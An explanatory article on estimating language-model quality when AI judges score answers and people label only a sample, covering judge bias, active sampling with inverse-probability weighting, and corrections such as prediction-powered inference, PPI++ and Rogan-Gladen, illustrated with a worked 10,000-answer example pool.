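# Choosing test items actively and scoring them with AI judges: savings and biases in model evaluation

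## What does it mean to combine active sampling with an AI judge?

Evaluating a language model means giving it a set of questions or tasks and estimating how good its answers are on average. For many tasks, the only accepted measure of quality is the judgment of a competent person, whose time is expensive. Two methods reduce this cost. One uses another language model, called the *judge* or autorater, to grade the answers. The other, *active sampling*, has people grade only some of the answers and gives an answer a higher chance of selection when a human grade is likely to reveal more. A combined pipeline has the judge score every answer, and uses those scores to help decide which answers people grade and how to combine the human grades into a single estimate.

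In a combined pipeline, the judge's mistakes can affect the final figure through the scores, if the evaluator averages them, and through the choice of which answers people look at.

### Why the labels cost so much

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key, but a summary, a legal memo or a piece of advice has no key, because many differently worded answers can be equally right. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE do badly on these open-ended tasks because they measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) reports human judgments of answers from several question-answering systems. Of the 1,455 distinct answers, 815 were correct according to the annotators but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE's scale from 0 to 1. One system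 correctly explained onomatopoeia as naming a thing by imitating its sound, but its answer scored 0.23 because the reference answer put the same idea in other words.

So evaluators pay people to judge models' work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals in each occupation to compare the results with a human expert's work. Each model needed 1,980 comparisons, nine for each of 220 tasks, and a comparison took over an hour on average. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,069 judgments from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks and valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment. Medical specialists can cost far more, with *Metric Match* (2026) citing up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

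An AI judge is much cheaper than human annotators. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, a judge graded 2,304 reports for $629, about 27 cents each. Ten PhD-level annotators covered 12 reports, but they gave every grading criterion two independent labels, and a third person settled disagreements.

The usual name for this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The evaluator asks the judge to score one answer or choose the better of two, and can supply a reference solution where one exists. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tried, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement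 between experts, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. An agreement rate measures how often the judge and a person reach the same verdict on a single case. It does not show whether their disagreements cancel out in an average score or bias it in one direction.

### The pool, the target and the ways to miss it

The *pool* is the full set of model answers whose average quality the evaluator wants to know. Each answer has a *human label*, H, which is the rating a person would give it, whether or not anyone has asked for that rating yet. It also has a judge's score, G. If people pass or fail each answer, H is 1 or 0. The *target* is the average of H over the whole pool, so "error" here always means distance from what people would say.

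An evaluator with labels for only part of the pool can miss the target in two ways. If the whole exercise were repeated many times with a fresh sample each time, *bias* would be the distance between the average estimate and the target, and *variance* would measure how widely the estimates scatter around their average. *Mean squared error*, the usual overall measure, is the variance plus the square of the bias. More labels reduce the variance but not a bias built into the procedure.

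The *example pool* is an invented set of 10,000 answers. By human standards, 90% of its 8,000 easy answers and 40% of its 2,000 hard ones pass, so the target is an overall pass rate of 80%. The judge errs on 5% of the easy answers, wrongly passing as many as it wrongly fails. It errs on 30% of the hard ones, and all of these errors are wrong passes.

| | Easy | Hard | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
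| Answers | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Human passes | 7,200 (90%) | 800 (40%) | 8,000 (80%) |
| Judge passes, people fail | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Judge fails, people pass | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Judge's passes | 7,200 (90%) | 1,400 (70%) | 8,600 (86%) |

*Judge bias* is the judge's average score minus the average human label on the same answers. In this pool it is 6 percentage points, all from the hard answers, because the judge's errors on the easy ones cancel out.

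Now suppose the evaluator ignores the judge and has people label 500 answers drawn at random. The estimate has no bias. Its standard error, the typical size of the scatter, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 points (ignoring a small gain from the finite pool). The mean squared error is 3.2 squared points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. The 95% means that if the evaluator drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the target. The share that actually do is the interval's *coverage*. If a method's nominal 95% intervals cover the target only 70% of the time, evaluators who rely on the stated 95% will be overconfident.

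In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) measure savings by the *effective sample size*, which is the number of randomly chosen human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. If 100 human labels plus the judge's scores give the same precision as 150 randomly chosen human labels alone, the effective sample size is 150.

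### Selection bias and its cure

In the example pool, random sampling would put about 400 of the 500 labels on easy answers, where they reveal little because the judge is nearly always right. An active sampler shifts labels toward the hard answers. Suppose the evaluator can tell the two groups apart beforehand, say by subject, without knowing which individual answers pass, and the sampler selects 310 easy and 190 hard answers.

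People will pass about 279 of the easy answers and 76 of the hard ones, or 355 out of 500 (71%). These human labels are all correct, but their plain average is still 9 points too low, which is further from the truth than the average of the judge's own verdicts on the whole pool. Ten times as many labels in the same proportions would give 71% again, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong number. At 500 labels, the mean squared error is about 84 squared points, of which 81 come from squared bias, compared with 3.2 for random sampling.

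*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the evaluator labels the points on which a model is least certain, those points tend to be harder than average, so the model looks worse than it is. The paper adds that this effect is stronger for overconfident models, so it can also distort a comparison between two models.

The correction uses the *inclusion probability*, π, which is the chance that the evaluator sends a given answer to a person. For an easy answer π is 310/8,000, or 3.9%, and for a hard one it is 190/2,000, or 9.5%. *Inverse-probability weighting* counts each labelled answer 1/π times, so a labelled easy answer represents about 25.8 answers in the pool and a labelled hard one about 10.5. The 279 easy passes count as 7,200 and the 76 hard passes as 800, for a total of 8,000 passes in 10,000 answers, which brings the estimate back to 80%.

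For a pool of N answers, the estimate is (1/N) × Σ H/π, summed over the labelled answers only. It is unbiased because each answer enters the sum with probability π and contributes H/π when it does, so its expected contribution is π × H/π = H. This holds whatever probabilities the evaluator chose, provided the evaluator knows each π and none is zero. The first condition rules out hand-picking answers that "look interesting". The second is needed because if the sampler never sent an easy answer to a person, no weight could recover the 90% pass rate among easy answers.

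Weighting removes bias but does not necessarily reduce variance. In the example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points when the evaluator fixes the number drawn from each group, compared with 1.8 for plain random sampling. But a sample of 400 easy and 100 hard answers, in proportion to the groups, would have almost the same standard error as the weighted estimate, so without the judge's scores the gain comes from sampling the groups separately. The extra labels on hard answers help only when the estimate also uses the judge's scores, because the remaining uncertainty is then about where the judge errs. Very small probabilities can also make the estimate unstable, since an answer with π of 0.1% gets a weight of 1,000 if it is drawn.

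### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians worked out the weighting long before anyone evaluated language models. de Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, trace modern sampling theory to Neyman's 1934 paper on sampling separately within groups, and credit Hansen and Hurwitz (1943) and Horvitz and Thompson (1952) with showing that unequal chances of selection still allow unbiased estimates. In language processing, Chaganty and colleagues proposed in 2018 to combine a cheap, biased metric with a few costly human judgments. Their method saved only 7–13% of the labelling cost, because the metrics available then tracked human opinion poorly and the annotators were noisy. They also suggested in passing that calibrated confidence estimates might allow more adaptive sampling. Kossen and colleagues coined the term "active testing" in 2021 for choosing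 test items by how informative they are expected to be and reweighting the result.

Later work adapted active testing to language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small, fixed model to pick the test items for a much larger one, and *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) groups test items by the tested model's internal activations. Much of this work avoids the hardest case, which is generated text without a checkable answer. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for generated text but tests it only on questions with checkable answers, so that grading errors would not affect the results.

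Researchers began combining active sampling with model predictions in 2024. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) gave a general method for collecting labels where a predictive model is uncertain and relying on its predictions elsewhere. Gligorić and colleagues applied the method to social science questions that year, using language models as the annotators. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to grading AI models, with the judge as a cheap "weak rater" and a person as an expensive "strong" one.

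### Three jobs for the judge

"Using an AI judge" can mean quite different things, and the consequences of a judge's error depend on which job the judge has.

The AI judge can supply the labels. The evaluator then averages the judge's scores and reports 86% for the example pool. This figure has no sampling error, because the judge scored every answer, but it includes the judge's full 6-point bias.

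An AI judge can be used to refine an estimate built on human labels. People label a random sample of the pool. The evaluator measures how far the judge's scores exceed the human labels on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's average over the whole pool. In the example, the difference will be about 6 points, which lowers the estimate from 86% to about 80%. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*. The human labels still define the answer, and a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

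The evaluator can also use the judge's scores to choose which answers people label, in which case the scores need not enter the average. The evaluator can sort the pool into *score strata*, groups of answers with similar judge's scores, then draw answers at random within each stratum and average their human labels. Weighting those averages by stratum size gives a *stratified human mean*. A judge that scores badly makes the strata less useful, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator fixes the number of labels per stratum before seeing any labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with this procedure, with labels in proportion to stratum size, and warns that the gains from sorting by score and from correcting by score can overlap, since both use the same information.

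Active sampling with an AI judge usually means running correction and selection together. In the pipeline that Gligorić and colleagues built, a language model labels every text and states its confidence in each label. A second, simpler model, trained on the human labels collected so far, predicts the size of the error from that confidence. Texts with a larger predicted error get a higher π. The final estimate starts from the language model's labels and adds the human corrections, each weighted by 1/π. A further setting reduces the influence of the language model's labels if they turn out to be poor. The savings from selection depend on the language model's stated confidence rising with its accuracy, as it did in their tests on politeness, stance and political bias.

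## What goes wrong if the judge's verdicts replace human labels altogether?

An evaluator who averages the judge's scores without human labels gets 86% on the example pool instead of 80%. Three numbers determine the size of that error.

### How the judge's errors add up

Let b be the share of answers that people would pass. The judge's *sensitivity*, p, is the share of those answers that it also passes. Its *specificity*, q, is the share of humanly failed answers that it fails. People fail a share 1 − b of the pool, and the judge wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q of those answers, which raises its average by (1 − q)(1 − b). It also wrongly fails a fraction 1 − p of the answers that people pass, which lowers its average by (1 − p)b. The difference is the judge bias:

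judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

In the example pool, the judge passes 7,800 of the 8,000 answers that people pass, so p is 0.975. It fails 1,200 of the 2,000 that people fail, so q is 0.6. The bias is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

The number of verdicts does not appear in the formula. If the 10,000 answers were a random sample from a much larger set, the judge's verdicts would give a 95% confidence interval of 85.3% to 86.7%, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around 86%. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) warns that extra data can make rankings "more confidently wrong" in this way. A 6-point bias contributes 36 squared points to the mean squared error. About 45 randomly chosen human labels would give the same mean squared error as all 10,000 of the judge's verdicts.

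The bias also changes with the quality of the model under test. With the same p and q, the judge would give a model with a true pass rate of 50% a score of about 69%. It would overrate every model below about 94% and underrate every model above that. It would also shrink the true gap of 30 points between a 50% model and an 80% model to about 17. The order of the models would stay the same, provided that p and q are the same for every model and add up to more than 1. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overrates models below 75% and underrates those above.

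The examples in a judge's prompt can also change its bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) held the answers fixed and varied only the worked examples in the judge's prompt. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, but agreement with people did not improve. An equal skew toward rejected answers had no comparable effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge's verdicts on individual answers remained unreliable.

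### Active sampling leaves the bias in place

Judge calls cost money too, so an evaluator might have the judge grade only a selected part of the pool. If the judge, instead of people, grades the active sample from the previous section, it passes 279 of the 310 easy answers and 133 of the 190 hard ones.

Inverse-probability weights make these passes count as 7,200 and 1,400. The estimate is then 86%, which is the judge's average over the whole pool and includes the judge's full bias.

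Without weights, the estimate is 412 out of 500, or 82.4%. This is closer to the truth only because two errors partly cancel. The judge's leniency adds 6 points, and the surplus of hard answers subtracts 3.6. An evaluator who drew 250 answers from each group would get exactly 80%, and one who drew 100 easy and 400 hard answers would get 74%.

The errors can also add up. If the judge's 600 errors on hard answers were all wrong fails instead of wrong passes, the weighted estimate would be 74% and the unweighted one 59.6%. Without human labels, the evaluator cannot tell which case applies.

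### Why high agreement is not enough

People usually justify relying on a judge by citing its agreement rate with human labels. In the example pool, the judge and people agree on 9,000 of 10,000 answers, a better rate than most published ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an agreement rate of r permits a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. If all 1,000 disagreements in the pool were wrong passes, the judge's pass rate would be 90%, and if all were wrong fails, it would be 70%.

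An evaluator who knows only the agreement rate r can therefore rank two models safely only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points here. Leading models often differ by a point or two. Dorner and colleagues point out that to rank such models, the judge would need to agree with people more than 99% of the time on every model.

They also show that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Their proof assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the judge passes any answer that matches its own. It also assumes that the models under test are strictly better than the judge, meaning that they are right wherever it is right and sometimes where it is wrong. If the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, every model matches it on those. On the other 20%, a model matches the judge only by making the same mistake. A model that is right 85% of the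 time makes the same mistake as the judge on 15% of the questions and scores 95%, while a model that is right 95% of the time scores 85%. A flawless model gets the lowest score, 80%.

Real models are not strictly ordered like this, but Dorner and colleagues cite earlier findings that a better classifier tends to be right on nearly everything a worse one gets right. They illustrated the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by replacing the answer key with one model's answers. In one demonstration, GPT-4, which answers 84% of MMLU correctly, graded Claude Sonnet and invented models made by correcting enough of Claude's mistakes to raise accuracy by 5 or 10 points. In another, Llama-3 70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the ten leading models of July 2024. Both judges got the ranking badly wrong.

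Dorner and colleagues simulated a much less accurate judge, which was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random. It did far less damage, leaving the models' ranking almost intact, because random mistakes hurt every model about equally. A real judge's mistakes favour models that make the same ones.

### Do newer judges do better?

The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, which are now old. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had many models judge one another on questions from the HELM leaderboard. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

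Newer judges have lost some of the known biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap ones but none in frontier ones. Judges' tendency to favor an answer because of its position in a pair has also shrunk, though not uniformly. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the win rate of the answer in one position differed from 50% by 19 points for the small Qwen 3 8B, 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.8 for the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro.

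Recent judges can also produce very similar rankings. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow complicated instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B ranked 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but disagreed on the level of the scores. They agreed on 94–96% of individual items, but chance alone would produce about 85% agreement because about 90% of the judged items pass under any judge. The gaps between models can change with the judge even when the ranking stays the same. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 led one category by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but by 8.2 and 5.0 points under judges from two other companies.

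However, agreement among judges is weak evidence that they agree with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human raters on samples from seven benchmarks. On essays by language learners, the judges gave exactly the human rating for 14% to 30% of the criteria, while individual raters matched their colleagues' average 51% of the time. All three judges gave lower scores than people did on six of the seven sets of ratings that used graded scales.

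Part of this difference may come from the instructions, since the judges read rewritten rubrics and the raters had the benchmarks' own. That could explain the bias but would not remove it from the average. Using more expensive models from the same three vendors did not change the overall pattern.

### Spreading a budget of judge calls

A judge's score for the same answer can vary from one call to the next. Several methods reduce this noise by choosing how many times to score each answer. Like active sampling, they put more effort where uncertainty is greater, but here the uncertainty is about the judge's score.

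*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives each next judge call to the answer with the largest σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the judge's scores on that answer and n is the number of calls it has had. If two answers have variances of 4 and 1, they get 80 and 20 of 100 calls. Because the variances are unknown at first, the method estimates them, starting with an equal number of calls per answer.

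They tested it on 1,000 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings, using 30 stored scores per answer from each of two small judges. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error on any answer was 0.27 after 50,000 calls. With equal allocation, the largest error was still 0.29 after 100,000 calls, so the method saved about half the calls. It saved less on the same judge's complexity scores.

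The errors in this experiment are distances from the judge's own average score. A single score can be written as

judge's score = human label + systematic error + noise

and repeated calls shrink only the noise. In the example pool, perfect knowledge of the judge's average on every answer would still give 86%. Saha and colleagues report separately that the scores correlate better with human ratings as the number of calls grows. But correlation is blind to a constant shift. A judge that scored every answer one point too high would correlate with people just as well as one with no bias.

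Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several judges with different prices. They prove that for each answer the evaluator should use only the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. The proof assumes that every judge's scores average to the same true score. Without that assumption, the rule can go badly wrong because it accounts for variance but not bias. The evaluator would send every call to a cheap judge that gives nearly the same wrong score each time.

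Lee and colleagues' test on HelpSteer2 also takes its true scores from the judges. They kept only the answers for which three judges had the same most frequent score, and treated that score as the truth. Even then, the error curves flattened above zero, which they suggest may reflect a gap between the judges' averages and the consensus. They acknowledge that the judges' scores alone cannot identify the true score if the judges have a lasting bias. Human labels on some of the answers can identify it, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

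### Does a panel of judges cure the problem?

Another common proposal is to let several different models vote. It rests on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that every voter is right more often than not and they err independently.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far this holds for nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main experiment, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the correct answer.

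The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 therefore have about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, or 5.1%. Kohli calculates that this would have happened on fewer than one item if they had erred independently. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Their shared errors also leaned toward "contradiction", and overuse of that verdict accounted for about half of the confusions on the items that all nine got wrong.

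The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Using judges from different companies didn't help much either, since each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

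The nine judges had only 2.7 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of the 100 people agreed, so the low number is not due only to ambiguous items, where the majority label may not be correct. They had two effective votes on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. Kohli did not test the grading of long, open-ended answers, where the correlation could be different.

A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labels for e-commerce products, estimates 2.6 effective votes for a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. A panel may also be the best option for an evaluator who lacks correct labels, because finding the best single judge requires them.

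Even independent errors would not remove the bias. Suppose nine judges graded the example pool, each with the original judge's error rates, and their errors were independent within the easy and the hard group. A majority vote would correct nearly all the mistakes on easy answers. But each judge would pass half of the 1,200 hard answers that people fail, and so would the majority. The panel's score would be 86.4%, slightly worse than a single judge's, because a single judge's wrong fails on easy answers offset some of its wrong passes.

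If the evaluator averages the judges' scores instead of counting votes, the panel's bias is the average of its members' biases, so it disappears only if lenient and strict judges balance out. The judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested were mostly biased in the same direction, and they agreed with one another more than with people on all seven sets of graded ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports one such shared bias. Judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Additional judges with this bias would agree with the others about wordiness without bringing the panel closer to the human ratings.

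## How can a few human labels correct the judge?

Human labels on a random sample of the pool can reveal a bias that all the judges share, which adding more judges cannot do. Suppose the judge scores all 10,000 answers in the example pool and people label a random 500 of them.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in the first section, takes the judge's average score over the whole pool and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled answers, G − H.

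Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for scientific data from fields such as astronomy and genomics. *AutoEval Done Right* applied it to the evaluation of AI models, including comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. As a formula:

PPI estimate = (average of G over the pool) − (average of G − H over the labelled answers)

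The estimate is unbiased because the judge's average error in a random sample equals, over many repetitions, its average error in the pool. The judge does not have to be accurate, but its scores must not depend on the labels that correct them, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. An evaluator breaks this condition by rewriting the judge's prompt until the verdicts match the 500 labels. The judge's errors would then be smaller on those answers than on the others, so the correction would be too small.

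Dorner and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as

Var(G)/N + Var(G − H)/n

where n is the number of human labels and N is the number of answers that only the judge scores. The first term matters when the pool is itself a sample from some larger set. It drops out here because the target is the average over the pool, and the judge has scored all of it.

In the example pool, G − H is 0 for 90% of the answers, +1 for 8% and −1 for 2%. Its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, compared with 0.16 for H. With 500 human labels, the standard error is 1.4 points if the labels are used to correct the judge and 1.8 points if they are used alone. Matching the smaller error without the judge would take about 830 labels.

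### Choosing how much weight the judge gets

Plain PPI can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone if the judge is bad. If the judge tossed a coin for each item, the variance of G − H would be 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would rise to 2.9 points, and the 500 labels would give only as much precision as 195 labels used without the judge.

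Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight, λ:

PPI++ estimate = (average of H over the labelled answers) + λ × (average of G over the pool − average of G over the labelled answers)

The term in the second pair of brackets measures how much the judge's scores differ between the pool and the labelled sample. If the judge passes 86% of the pool but only 84% of the labelled answers, the sample is probably a little worse than the pool, so the estimate should move up. This difference is zero on average, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

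When the pool is much larger than the labelled sample, the variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(G, H) / Var(G)

The covariance in the numerator measures how much the judge's scores and the human labels vary together. It is zero for the coin-tossing judge, which therefore gets no weight. A judge that tends to fail good answers and pass bad ones gets a negative weight, so even its verdicts are useful. In the example pool, λ is 0.092/0.1204, or about 0.76. The standard error is 1.34 points, slightly smaller than with plain PPI, and the 500 labels give an estimate as precise as about 890 labels would without the judge.

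When the judge only passes or fails answers, the weight λ is the difference between the share of judge-passed answers that people also pass and the share of judge-failed answers that people pass. In the example pool, these shares are 90.7% and 14.3%, so λ is 0.76. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent to replacing every pass from the judge with 0.907 and every fail with 0.143. The judge passes 86% of the pool, so the average is then 0.86 × 0.907 + 0.14 × 0.143 = 0.80.

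The same replacement works for a judge that gives marks out of five. For each mark, the evaluator averages the human labels of the answers that received it, then replaces the mark with that average. A single λ can only stretch or shrink the judge's scale. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, replacing each score separately gave narrower confidence intervals when the relation between judge scores and human ratings was not a straight line.

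The evaluator has to estimate λ from the labelled answers. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic prove that, with enough labels, the resulting score is at least as precise as one based on human labels alone. That guarantee does not cover very small samples, where the estimate of λ can be far off.

### A correction from medical testing

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction that uses the test's sensitivity and specificity, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends it for AI judges.

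With sensitivity p, specificity q and true pass rate b, as before,

judge's pass rate = p × b + (1 − q) × (1 − b) = (p + q − 1) × b + (1 − q)

The quantity p + q − 1 is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. Solving for b gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

b = (judge's pass rate + q − 1) / J

In the example pool, J is 0.975 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.575, and the estimate is (0.86 + 0.6 − 1)/0.575 = 0.80.

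PPI and Rogan-Gladen both recover the target, but under different assumptions. PPI requires the judge's average error to be the same on the labelled answers as in the pool. Rogan-Gladen requires p and q to be the same, but the share of good answers can differ. Suppose the 500 labels come from an older set of answers of which people passed only half, and the judge has the same p and q there. Its bias on the older set is 18.75 points, so PPI would subtract too much and report about 67%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 80%. This is the main argument for the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

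However, a set with a different share of good answers often differs in other ways. In the example pool, the judge's specificity is 75% on easy answers and 50% on hard ones. Rogan-Gladen would give about 84% if people labelled only easy answers and 72% if they labelled only hard ones. PPI would do worse, with estimates of 86% and 56%. Drawing the labels at random from the pool solves the problem for both methods but removes Rogan-Gladen's main advantage.

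### Which correction is more precise?

Chen and colleagues prove that when the items to label are chosen at random and verdicts are pass or fail, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equal. PPI++ with the best weight has a lower variance than either, and no method that makes equally weak assumptions has a lower variance than PPI++ in large samples.

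The table compares the methods on the example pool, using 500 random labels. The last two columns show the results for a much weaker judge, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6.

| Method | Standard error, J = 0.575 | Labels' worth | Standard error, J = 0.2 | Labels' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.8 points | 500 | 1.8 points | 500 |
| PPI | 1.4 | 830 | 2.6 | 234 |
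| PPI++ with the best weight | 1.3 | 892 | 1.8 | 513 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0 | 392 | 11.0 | 13 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge, even with the better judge, for two reasons. It uses the human labels only to estimate p and q, and throws away the share of passes among the labelled answers, which is itself an unbiased estimate of the target. It also divides by J, which magnifies the sampling errors in p and q, so the variance grows in proportion to 1/J². Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that this instability comes from the formula and not from the estimation problem, since PPI++ degrades much more gently. But Fiedler warns that when J is low, changing the estimator is often not enough, and evaluators should treat all the estimates with more caution.

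*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* acknowledges that its method beats human labels alone only for some combinations of p, q and b. To reduce the variance, it proposes running a small pilot and then adjusting how many answers that people passed and how many that they failed go into the labelled set. In the example pool, the best split of 500 labels is about 280 passed and 220 failed answers, which would lower the standard error from 2.0 points to 1.7. An evaluator can choose this split from an archive of labelled answers, but not when labelling new ones, because nobody knows which answers people will fail until they grade them.

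Chen and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and on human votes from Chatbot Arena. In the simulations, when the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The Arena test compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair, and the methods could use only a random tenth of the votes as human labels. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

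Over 1,000 random splits of the votes, the 90% confidence intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. An interval 96 points wide includes almost every possible win rate. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true win rate.

PPI++ and two methods equivalent to it in large samples were the most precise of these corrections. But 41 to 49 human votes alone give a 90% interval at most 26 points wide by the usual formula. The experiment, with judges this weak and so few labels, shows that PPI++ corrects the bias in the judge's verdicts, but not that it reduces the number of human labels needed.

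### Accepting a small bias

*Maximum likelihood*, one of the methods that match PPI++, finds the values of b, p and q that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. With few labels, the fitted p and q can be implausible. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, therefore restrict each rate to an interval, calculated from the labelled answers, that should contain the true rate with 75% probability. More labels give narrower intervals.

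The restriction lowers the variance but can introduce bias. On a dataset for detecting unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

Shen and colleagues analyse the trade-off for the simpler case where the evaluator fixes p and q at single values. If those values are slightly wrong, the bias remains however many labels the evaluator collects, while the variance of the unrestricted method keeps falling. The restricted method can therefore be more accurate than the unrestricted one when there are few labels, but less accurate when there are many. Their proofs do not cover ranges calculated from the same labels that the estimate uses, so the evidence for the practical version comes from experiments.

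### How many labels can the judge save?

PPI++ also shows how much a judge can help. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, the effective sample size grows by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example pool, ρ² is 0.44, so the factor is at most 1.78, however many answers the judge scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, no other unbiased method that uses only the random human labels and the judge's verdicts can do better.

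For such verdicts, ρ² can also be written in terms of J, the true pass rate b and the judge's pass rate g:

ρ² = J² × b(1 − b) / (g(1 − g))

If the judge in the example pool kept the same p and q as the model under test improved, the factor would fall from 1.78 at an 80% pass rate to 1.45 at 95% and 1.12 at 99%. Failures would be so rare that the judge's mistakes would outnumber them.

Dorner and colleagues derive a general limit from this. Suppose the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test gives a good answer. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the effective sample size.

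A favourable case shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the model passes 90% of the time and the judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers, failing every bad answer and an equal number of good ones. Only half the answers the judge fails are then bad. The factor is 1.8, and it approaches 2 as the model and the judge improve together.

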